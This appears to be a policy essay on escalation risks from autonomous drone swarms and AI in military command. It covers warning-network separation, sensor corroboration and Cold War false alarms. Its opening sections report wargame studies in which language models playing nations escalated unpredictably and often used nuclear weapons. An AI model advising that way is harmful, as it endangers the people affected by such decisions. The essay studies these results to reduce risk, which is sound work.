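Language models have begun to influence human commanders too. Keating reports that the general commanding American forces in South Korea said he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. A drone's firing software sorts sensor readings and applies firing rules in a fraction of a second, which doesn't require generating text about strategy. Simulations in which language models play governments can therefore show what advice a leader might get after a clash between two drone swarms, but not whether the swarms would start one.

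In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary nations for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst-performing model was the only one not trained with human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with its expert players and found broad agreement but significant differences in particular choices. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models several times.

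In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations of nuclear crises using more recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. League and Dawson (2026) quote this figure in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* because their own results were so different.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons lab, set up a crisis between two nuclear powers with a long border dispute and let the models choose their own aims. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models started using nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

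League and Dawson suspect that the goal made the difference, but they ran each version only a few times. It might matter as much that their models could write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose running a single model a few hundred times to separate the two explanations. If they are right about goals, an admiral who asks a language model how to keep control of the strait may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks how to avoid a war there.

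More runs would not correct a model's bias, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the simulated world.

Users may be able to reduce escalation quite easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment using Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times.

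| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Model first writes down a plan that balances aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Almost no randomness in the model's output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking for ways to de-escalate also eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced average escalation by only 8%. Some escalation remained in every version. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, their results come from one small model, and an official who wants to win may not think to ask for ways to back down.

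They also did not measure whether the imaginary nations achieved their aims, so a nation can score low on escalation and still have failed to deter. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared how an all-human American security council and one that used AI handled a simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. The human council sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war, and China backed down. One comparison proves little, since the people playing China might have chosen differently another time, but it is a reason not to assume that the most cautious adviser is the safest.

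These simulations varied the models, their instructions and the scenarios, but not whether an opponent's weapons could fire without human approval. Researchers could easily add that variable and run the simulations thousands of times. The results would show how models advise leaders who face automated forces, but researchers would still need human participants to learn how commanders behave when they are afraid.

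### The missing experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts, most of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. But none of the studies described here directly tested whether people fire sooner because they believe a rival is automated. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI in general, and Schwartz and Horowitz varied whether a nuclear threat was automated, but neither let people fire first out of fear.

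An experiment could use the two swarms in the strait. Each player would command one and receive the same briefing about the rival's numbers, range and aims. The researchers would randomly tell players that the rival's drones need human approval to fire, that they fire without it, or that nobody knows which is true. They would also vary whether the player's own force could survive a first salvo.

The players would then see a series of alerts, each with a stated chance that an attack had begun, and choose whether to hold or fire. This would directly measure each player's critical risk, the chance at which she switches from holding to firing. If the argument about waiting is right, players should fire on weaker evidence when the rival is automated, and the difference should be largest among those whose own force is exposed. If the difference is just as large among those whose force is protected,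 players may simply distrust machines. If players wait for the same evidence whatever they hear about the rival, the case for "use it or lose it" pressure from automation would look much weaker.

To measure reciprocal automation separately, the researchers would ask each player to decide, before the alerts begin, whether her own drones need approval. If players who face an automated rival remove the approval rule more often than other players do, they are automating in response. The researchers could also include a rival with very fast human crews, to see whether players fear the machines themselves or only their speed. In a later stage, two players would face each other, so that each one's fear could increase the other's.

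The number of players a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that, facing an even chance of attack, 20% of players fire if the rival needs human approval and 50% fire if the rival is automated. About 40 players in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 30% and 45%, they would need about 160 in each group, which probably means using cadets or the public as well as senior officers. Showing that the effect depends on whether a force is exposed would take even more players.

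Researchers have run similar wargames on other technologies. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in which some players could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A similar game could replace the cyber weakness with a rival's automated swarm.

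Players might still fire more freely than real commanders because, as League and Dawson point out, games give people a strong bias towards action. Paying players a bonus that they lose if a fight starts would help a little, though losing a bonus is a poor substitute for risking a crew. Comparing groups would still be informative because every group would share the bias, but the share of players who fired would be a bad forecast of how often navies would fire.

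A fight that begins in software does not depend on what an admiral believes, so it needs a different test. Two teams could write control software for opposing swarms without seeing each other's work. Researchers could then run the swarms against each other thousands of times in simulation, with occasional false alarms, and count how often one mistaken shot grew into a battle. They could repeat the test with unarmed drones at sea, where glare and lost radio links might disrupt the software in ways that a simulation would miss.

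## Would separating warning networks from weapons networks reduce the pressure?

If software mistakes a glint of sunlight in the strait for an attack, the error is dangerous because the same software can also fire. One remedy is to put detection and firing on separate networks. The warning network (the sensors, links and analysts that detect and report a possible attack) could wake officers, turn on radars and ready the defences, but it could not assign targets or release weapons. Only the engagement network could do that, and besides the warning it would need either an order from a person or an incoming missile detected by a weapon's own radar.

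### One false track in two systems

Suppose a camera on one of the admiral's drones picks up sunlight reflecting off a wave, and its software reports a missile launch from the far shore. No missile appears, so the software drops the track after 20 seconds. The timings below are invented.

| Seconds | Joined system | Separated system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Software labels the flash a missile launch | Software labels the flash a missile launch |
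| 3 | Every unit receives the track, including the weapons | Officers and defensive crews receive an alert |
| 5 | Targeting software assigns the "launcher" to a coastal battery | Radars turn on and interceptors stand ready |
| 6 | The battery fires | The ships' own radars find nothing to shoot at |
| 20 | The track disappears while the battery's missile is in flight | The track disappears and the alert ends |

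Separating the networks would not prevent false warnings, but it would give operators time to cancel them before a weapon fires. American missile warning already relies on having this time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Under the instruction, operators who send troops in the field a false missile report must immediately send a cancellation and correct the report by voice. If the errors continue, they can shut off the outgoing links. These steps don't help if a weapon has already fired in response to the first report.

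### What to separate

Separating authority is the cheapest option. The two networks can share everything else, but the rules forbid software to fire on a warning alone. However, a commander can undo this in a moment. Separate software makes it less likely that one bug or intruder will corrupt both warning and targeting. Separate data links carry warnings to people on channels that the weapons do not receive. Separate hardware means different satellites, radars and computers, so one network can survive the loss of the other, but it costs far more.

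The American system that Hayes describes is separate in some of these ways and joined in others. Strategic warning, which goes to the president, has to be unambiguous. Theatre warning, which goes to forces in the field, is allowed more false reports in exchange for speed because short-range missiles arrive so soon. The two kinds travel over separate communication systems but depend on the same infrared satellites. Ground stations can also feed theatre warnings directly into Link-16, a radio network that military units use to share tactical data. Radars in Greenland, California and England both warn of nuclear attack and supply the tracks that missile defences use to engage their targets.

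The warnings most likely to be false are therefore sent over the networks most closely connected to the weapons. This is reasonable while the warnings are mainly used to get troops under cover, since taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. But if an autonomous weapon could fire on a Link-16 track, it could open fire on evidence that was only meant to be strong enough to send troops to shelter.

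Commanders may also relax safeguards in a crisis. In peacetime, the operators who send theatre warnings must take two actions to release a report, which guards against accidental releases. Under the 2011 instruction, a site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but the admiral would face the same temptation to remove a delay when mistakes were most dangerous.

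### Blinding the other side

Separation also helps once fighting has begun. An admiral under attack from a swarm will want to destroy the links that direct it. If her rival's warnings travel over the same links, he also loses his warnings and cannot tell whether she is stopping a swarm or starting a larger war. With separate networks, she can attack one and spare the other, provided she knows which is which. CSIS similarly concluded from its wargames that states will need to counter a rival's algorithms without blinding the rival, in case it has an automated retaliation system like the Soviet Perimeter.

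Blinding is most dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors or links, which is known as entanglement. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that American nuclear command depends on more than 200 systems, most of which also support conventional missions. They describe a continuous cycle in which warning sensors feed the software that advises commanders, and both feed targeting.

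*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that is meant to win a conventional battle but also damages the enemy's nuclear command system. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of China or Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past regional defences. Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Even if it did not, it might fear losing the information it would need to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear missiles later, and this "use it or lose it" pressure might lead it to act while it still could.

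The same could happen in reverse. Acton and his co-authors think that if the United States destroyed Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its long-range missiles to launch at very short notice. In 2019, Acton thought China seemed to be considering launching its missiles on warning of an attack, at least during a crisis. If China adopted that plan and then lost its warning systems, it might fear losing its missiles too unless it fired them.

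An enemy would have less to gain by attacking a satellite that only gives warning than one that also guides offensive weapons. The warning satellite would remain a tempting target, though, as long as its warnings helped missile defences. Separating warning from weapons also does not by itself disentangle nuclear from conventional forces, because the same satellite can still warn of both kinds of attack.

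### A rarer but more alarming attack

The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that if American warning and command systems had only nuclear functions, an enemy would attack them only to prepare a nuclear strike, and a nuclear response would have some logic. A dedicated warning network therefore gives an enemy fewer reasons to attack it, but makes any attack on it more alarming.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival planning an all-out attack blinds the admiral's warning network 80% of the time, whether or not the network shares links with her weapons. A rival who wants only a limited fight blinds it 60% of the time if it shares those links and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

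| | Shared links | Separate links |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of an all-out attack rises from 30% to | 36% | 77% |
| Her estimate of an all-out attack rises from 55% to | 62% | 91% |

With the original critical risk of 57%, an admiral who initially puts the risk at 30% would hold fire after being blinded if her networks shared links, because the blinding would be weak evidence of her rival's intentions. With separate links she would fire, and in 7% of such crises she would mistakenly fire at a rival who wanted only a limited fight. An admiral who initially puts the risk at 55% would fire after being blinded in either case, making that mistake in 27% of crises with shared links and 4.5% with separate ones. On these figures, separation helps most when both sides are already very suspicious.

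This argument assumes that leaders weigh an ambiguous attack calmly. Acton and his co-authors expect the opposite in wartime, particularly from leaders who have never taken inadvertent escalation seriously. Such leaders may treat any loss of warning as proof of the worst-case explanation, so the most important thing in their case is to make such losses less frequent.

The main critics of the entanglement argument, Don Snyder and Alexis Blanc of RAND, call the concerns overstated and the risks manageable in *Unraveling Entanglement*, a study commissioned by the command in charge of American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. They found that the United States never fully separated its nuclear and conventional command systems during the Cold War, and no evidence that fear of entanglement shaped its choices. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since a radar generally can't tell a nuclear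 warhead from a conventional one.

They recommend having many different systems and telling leaders in advance how those systems would fail under attack, so that the pattern of losses doesn't surprise leaders into escalating. They admit that spare systems also make an enemy less reluctant to attack any one of them. They also accept that conventional weapons can now threaten nuclear command in ways they couldn't during the Cold War, which weakens their historical argument. Their point about radars is convincing, but it applies to separating nuclear from conventional warning, and a state can still bar a radar from launching a missile even if the radar cannot identify a warhead.

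The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* goes further, arguing that states have attacked systems that could serve both nuclear and conventional purposes without causing a nuclear war, and that such entanglement may even deter attacks by making them look too risky. These points count against the view that escalation is automatic, but history offers little guidance about an attack that blinds a major nuclear power in the middle of a war.

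### The case for joining everything

American forces are moving towards connected networks for a serious military reason. *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2*, a paper from AFA, an association that campaigns for American air power, argues that the United States may not be able to outproduce China and so must find and destroy targets faster. It compares this with the Battle of Britain in 1940, when radar and a good command system let a smaller British air force send its fighters where they were needed.

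The comparison also supports keeping authority over weapons separate from the warning network. British radar stations could not launch a fighter. Their reports went quickly to a filter room, where staff compared and corrected them, and controllers then decided which squadrons to send. Readying defences on a warning is safer than firing on one, but it is still dangerous. Even with people making these decisions, a false alarm on 6 September 1939 sent British fighters into the air, and Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes.

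Connecting warning and weapons networks can make a force harder to disarm. If any surviving radar can guide any surviving launcher, losing one radar matters less, so a commander has less to lose by waiting. Completely separating the networks would remove that advantage.

The American programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is a collection of projects rather than a single system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* describes its aim as connecting "selected" American assets, though enthusiasts talk of linking every sensor to every weapon. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a first working version in February 2024. A year later, GAO (2025) found that the armed services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals, six years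 into the effort.

By 2026 the Pentagon was spending heavily to fix this. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included more than $2 billion for command software and support, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*. Over $1.5 billion of that would give more users access to Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff find targets. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with its own new network by the end of fiscal 2032 but has not identified which units will get it each year. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better schedule and cost information before the Army expands the project.

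Claims about speed need some caution. Osborn (2026) writes in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* that the Army now goes from identifying a target to attacking it in milliseconds, but soon afterwards says the time has fallen from minutes to seconds. The officer he quotes says only that the work is faster and more accurate than before.

The Pentagon launched its Agent Network in June 2026. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting decisions. By this description, the Pentagon is joining the data and much of the software but keeping authority separate. A false track could then reach a commander as a finished plan of attack, and her approval would be the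 last check before an attack.

China is pursuing its own version of CJADC2, or a countermeasure to it, called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, according to *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024). If each side builds a faster network because it expects the other to, both will see separating warning networks from weapons networks as a disadvantage.

### Who can afford the delay

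The main objection to separation is that it adds delay. Suppose an officer needs 40 seconds to read a warning and pass an order to the engagement network. With 300 seconds of warning, the ship's crew would have 110 seconds for judgement instead of 150. With 120 seconds of warning, the crew would be 70 seconds short instead of 30.

Delay makes waiting more frightening only if the force would lose more because of it. If the delay adds 30 to the admiral's loss from waiting, her critical risk falls from 57% to 40%. If her force can survive a first blow and the delay adds only 5, her critical risk falls from 80% to 73%, so she can still wait at fairly high levels of risk. A government that wants to separate its networks should therefore protect its forces first, or at the same time.

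The delay that separation adds is too long for two swarms 300 metres apart, because a drone can cross the gap in 10 seconds. Each autonomous drone also carries its own sensor and warhead, so it can attack on a false track that never passes through a wider network. Moving the swarms 3 kilometres apart would give officers 100 seconds. Even at closer range, separation can stop the drones' reports from triggering the coastal battery, which can wait because its targets on the far shore will usually still be there in a few minutes.

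Point defences don't need to wait for the officer, because they can fire at incoming missiles that their own radars detect. The delay matters least for long-range weapons that attack ships, bases and launchers, which are also the weapons most likely to turn a clash between drones into a war.

### Separating alone

A state that separates its networks alone is immediately better protected against false alarms, because errors in its warning network can no longer pass directly to its weapons. But only that state's response is slowed, and a rival who knew about the delay might try to exploit it. Separating alone is therefore worthwhile only for a state whose forces can survive a first strike.

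Separating the networks protects a state from being blinded only if its rival knows which systems only give warning and chooses to spare them. In 2018 Acton and his co-authors thought only unilateral steps were realistic, beginning with teaching leaders how an enemy might misread their attacks. They doubted that China would want to disentangle its nuclear and conventional forces, because entanglement may help deter American attacks on the conventional ones. They saw cost as the main barrier for Russia.

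A rival could see separate satellites and radar stations, but not the software or the rules on who may fire. Snyder and Blanc argue that even separate hardware proves little, because nothing physical stops a state from using a supposedly nuclear-only system in a conventional war. Only continuous and invasive inspections could confirm that the system stayed nuclear-only. Similarly, an admiral could declare a radar to be for warning alone and still use it to aim missiles. If her rival caught her doing so, he would have little reason to spare her other warning radars.

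One state might try to check that the other's networks are separate by breaking into its warning network, but that could cause the fear that separation was meant to remove. Acton and his co-authors point out that the target may think code meant only to gather intelligence is a weapon. Acton has suggested a norm against any cyber interference with command and warning systems, and an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, where the most important warning satellites orbit. He expects both to be very hard to define and put into practice. The altitude limit would at least be easier to monitor, because other states can track a test in space.

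## How much confirmation should be required before a weapon may fire?

Separate networks give an officer time to check a warning, but she also needs a second source to check it against. If she rechecks with the same camera that registered sunlight as a launch, she may get the same false alarm. Corroboration means confirming an apparent attack through a source that doesn't share the first one's faults. This takes time, and an admiral who fears a fast attack may think she doesn't have enough.

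### Heat and radar

The United States relies on two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack, as Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile, within minutes if a submarine fired it and several minutes later if it came from a silo in the Soviet Union. Engineers call this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical phenomena.

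Infrared satellites and radars also tend to fail for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble hot exhaust in a satellite's infrared data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In October 1979 an American radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and produced a false warning of a submarine-launched missile. An infrared satellite would have detected no burning motor.

American officers often had to make such checks. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents led to a second kind of conference that brought in more senior people. None was an attack or led to the final kind of conference, which would have included the president.

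### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. Someone had accidentally put a test scenario into the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, explained to President Carter how officers found the mistake. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers noticed discrepancies within about a minute and judged the warning false in under six minutes. Fighters and an airborne command post still took off, though Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

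At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they also ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were receiving warnings of different attacks.

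The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the equipment again to find the fault and reproduced the false warning, which sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft. The chip cost 46 cents, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that fixing it and the weaknesses in testing had cost more than $16 million.

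Neither American alarm began with a sensor. A second satellite would not have helped if its data had reached the bombers' command post through the same faulty chip. The officers could find the error because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. Sources used to confirm a warning must therefore be independent along the whole path from the sensor to the officer. In 1980 the American system only partly met this standard, because several radars sent their data only to NORAD. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

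A satellite error caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, in command of a warning bunker south of Moscow, received a report of a missile launch from the United States, and then of four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov decided that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that he checked for visual confirmation of the launch. Soviet radar showed nothing either, but this meant little at first, because radar would have detected the missiles only some minutes later. It is less certain how long Petrov took to decide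 than how long the American officers took.

Petrov's five launch reports all came from one satellite, so the later ones did little to confirm the first. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that the sun could not dazzle both at once. Two sensors of the same kind can therefore be independent in how sunlight affects them and still share a software error. American theatre warning has a similar standard. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes examined, a region gets the top rating for satellite coverage only if two satellites can see all of it from different angles.

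Americans disagreed about how worrying these episodes were. Hart and Goldwater said that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who saw a disturbing complacency in how officials handled false alerts. Both views have some merit. The bombers were many steps away from attacking anyone, but their crews had started the engines on a warning that no sensor supported. Hart and Goldwater were reassured mainly because only trained people could order a response, which isn't true of a weapon that fires by itself.

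### What a second alarm is worth

The value of a second sensor depends on how rare attacks are. As an invented example, suppose a rival could attack on a million occasions and does so on 100 of them. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other occasions. A single sensor would detect 99 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. The table shows the results under stricter rules.

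| Evidence required | Attacks missed | False alarms per million occasions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 2% | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 2% | 100 | 49% |
| Any two of three independent sensors | 0.03% | 3 | 97% |
| Any two of three, with a tenth of false alarms shared by all | 0.03% | 100 | 49% |

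Requiring a second independent sensor to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it roughly doubles the number of missed attacks, since either sensor may fail to detect one. Adding a third independent sensor and requiring any two to agree avoids most of those extra misses. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects every sensor, such as a shared computer, an alarm is about as likely to be false as real. Requiring all three sensors to agree would still leave the chance that an alarm is real at 49%. Requiring a hundred to agree would lower that chance to about 27%, because in most real attacks at least one sensor would miss the attack, while false alarms with a shared cause would still trigger them all. If a swarm of identical drones all mistake the same glint for a rocket, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one drone's report.

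A second sensor can be just as useful when it detects nothing. If one sensor reports an attack and an independent one does not, the chance of an attack falls from 9% to 0.1%. This assumes that the second sensor is working and has had time to detect the attack. In the first minutes of Petrov's alarm, Soviet radar could not yet have detected one.

### When the admiral already expects an attack

Now suppose that a crisis leads the admiral to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm sounds. A single alarm then raises it to 91%. One alarm now seems conclusive, although the sensor is no more accurate than before.

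If she is right about the danger, it makes sense for her to trust the alarm. But if fear has made her exaggerate the danger and the real chance is still 1 in 10,000, an alarm will leave her 91% sure of an attack even though about ten out of eleven such alarms are false.

The admiral may also need less evidence to fire if she fears the rival's automation. With the original critical risk of 57%, she fires after a single alarm if she initially put the chance of attack above about 1 in 740. If she thinks the rival's drones are automated, her critical risk falls to 31%, and an initial chance of about 1 in 2,200 is enough. If her own force can survive a first strike, the initial chance has to be about 1 in 250. Expecting a fast automated attack may therefore lead her to act on one sensor's alarm in the crisis where a mistake would do the most harm.

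The Union of Concerned Scientists says that officers doubted the 1979 alarm from the start, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Petrov doubted his alarm during a much tenser period because a five-missile attack made no military sense to him. His reasoning would be less useful in the strait, where a real attack might well begin with a single drone.

A frightened admiral learns the most from a second sensor. If it detects nothing when it should have picked up a real attack, her estimate of the chance of attack falls from 91% to 9%, below every critical risk in the payoff table. Whether she should wait for it depends on how much damage her rival could do in the meantime. At 9%, with the original losses of 40, 100 and 70, she should always wait, because even never replying to a real attack would add only 30 to her loss. At 91%, she should wait only if the delay would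 add less than about 4 to her loss in a real attack. A one-second radar check might be quick enough, but a call to fleet headquarters probably would not.

### Waiting for the explosion

A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so the six minutes that officers needed in 1979 would have been a fifth of the flight time. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy many of the ground radars and command posts, so a government that waited too long might lose the sensors it needed for confirmation.

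Soviet leaders had less time. According to Forden and colleagues, Soviet radars gave them up to 15 minutes to decide, and the new satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. But a leader who insists on confirmation from both satellites and radars has to wait for the radars, so the satellites make the warning more reliable without giving him longer to act on it. Podvig similarly argues that Soviet satellites could confirm an attack but could not increase the time for a decision.

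According to Podvig, Soviet procedure required even stronger proof. After an alarm, leaders could send a preliminary command that allowed launch orders to pass through the system but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected would usually come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the response was not automatic, and leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion if they thought it was an accident.

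They could wait this long because they needed only a small part of their force to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet strategic forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure. The evidence on Soviet nuclear operations is thin, and his account relies partly on interviews and a former officer's book. But his account fits the payoff table, in which a state whose force can survive a first strike has time to seek better evidence.

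Russia may now require less proof of an attack before using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack, without waiting for an explosion. A 2024 revision added the massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig thinks this may be partly an attempt to keep attackers uncertain, and he expects the basic procedures have not changed. But the new wording might cover a large launch of conventional drones, and neither passage he quotes explains what makes data reliable.

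### When software checks software

AI could speed up corroboration. Saltini and colleagues expect warning systems to use AI to combine data from several kinds of sensor, which could reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. AI can compare a camera image with a radar track in far less time than an officer would need to look at either.

But if one program interprets both the camera and the radar, a flaw in that program can produce the same mistake twice. Buying two programs from different companies may not solve this. Few recordings exist of real attacks by large autonomous swarms, so both companies might train their software on the same simulated attacks or adapt the same underlying model. Their programs could then make the same errors in recognizing an attack. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, said AI would let allies contribute through shared datasets.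 Sharing data may improve each ally's warnings but make those warnings less useful for checking one another.

Engineers can test for shared mistakes. With the false alarm rate in the example, each program should give about 10 false alarms in 10,000 harmless scenes. If the programs are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on even one of the same scenes is only about 1 in 100, so a single shared mistake would be a strong sign that they are not independent. But the test can only include scenes the engineers thought of, which may not include an unusual reflection like the one that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm.

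One sensor can also influence another. Radar software might accept weaker evidence in a place where the camera has just reported a launch. This helps the radar find real missiles but also makes it more likely to confirm the camera's errors. If the camera's report raises the radar's chance of a false alarm from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of an attack when both sensors raise an alarm is 66% instead of 99%.

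Combining the data can also hide disagreement. Suppose the camera software is 98% sure of an attack and the radar software puts the chance at zero. A program that averages them would report 49%, the same figure it would give if both were undecided. An admiral should probably suspect a faulty camera in the first case and look for more evidence in the second, but she can't tell from the average which case she faces. In June 1980, officers recognised that the missile warning was false partly because their command posts were receiving different missile counts. Software that merged those counts might have removed that clue. The admiral's display should therefore show what each sensor detected as well as the combined estimate, though automation bias may lead her to look only at the estimate.

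A rival might also fool the sensors on purpose. Requiring two kinds of sensor to detect an attack makes one harder to fake, because the rival would have to produce both a convincing flash and a convincing radar echo. It also makes a real attack easier to hide, because the rival needs to blind only one sensor. If the software treats a jammed radar as one that has detected nothing, the rival can jam the radar and attack. If it treats jamming as confirmation of an attack, a broken radar and a glint of sunlight could start a fight. It is safer for the software to treat a blinded sensor as no evidence either way and look for a different source.

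A rival could also try to use false alarms as cover, triggering several and then attacking once the admiral's staff had begun to dismiss them. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts in June 1980 even after officers had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

### A rule for two swarms

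Missile warning officers had minutes to check an alarm, but a drone can cross the gap between two swarms 300 metres apart in 10 seconds. If an interceptor needs 4 seconds to reach it, the defending software has 6 seconds to decide whether to fire. That leaves time for a 2-second radar check that something solid is approaching, which would rule out a glint of sunlight. At 100 metres, the drone would arrive in just over 3 seconds, before an interceptor could stop it even without a check. A rule requiring corroboration would therefore work only if the swarms also kept a minimum distance apart.

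A rule for the strait could bar a swarm from firing on a camera's report alone and require a different kind of sensor, with separate software, to detect the approaching weapon too. Any number of drones with the same cameras and software would count as one source. If the second sensor is blind, the drones could alert an officer and move away, but not fire. The rule should also be hard to relax in a crisis, unlike the American procedure that let a site commander drop one of the two actions needed to release a theatre warning.

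The evidence required should depend on what the swarm is about to do. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests asking, before acting on a warning from AI, whether the response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments that are hard to undo, and narrows later options. The table applies these questions to the strait. Its standards of evidence are illustrative and do not come from RSIS.

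| Response | Why the standard differs | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wake officers and save the sensor data | Invisible and easy to reverse | One alarm |
| Move the swarm back | Visible but reversible | One alarm |
| Shoot down an approaching drone | Visible and irreversible, but limited | Two kinds of sensor |
| Attack the rest of the rival's swarm | Likely to start a wider fight | Two kinds of sensor, an actual hit and an officer's order |
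| Fire on ships or the far shore | Likely to kill people and hard to contain | The same, with a separate report from another ship or aircraft |

Waiting for an actual hit is the conventional equivalent of the Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions, but the losses can be much smaller. If an admiral with 100 drones waits until one is destroyed, she loses 1% of her swarm and gets strong evidence of an attack, because an optical illusion can't destroy a drone. She would still need to rule out a collision or an accident. The losses would be much larger if the rival can destroy most of the swarm in one salvo, so the rule works best when she has spread her drones out or kept some in reserve.

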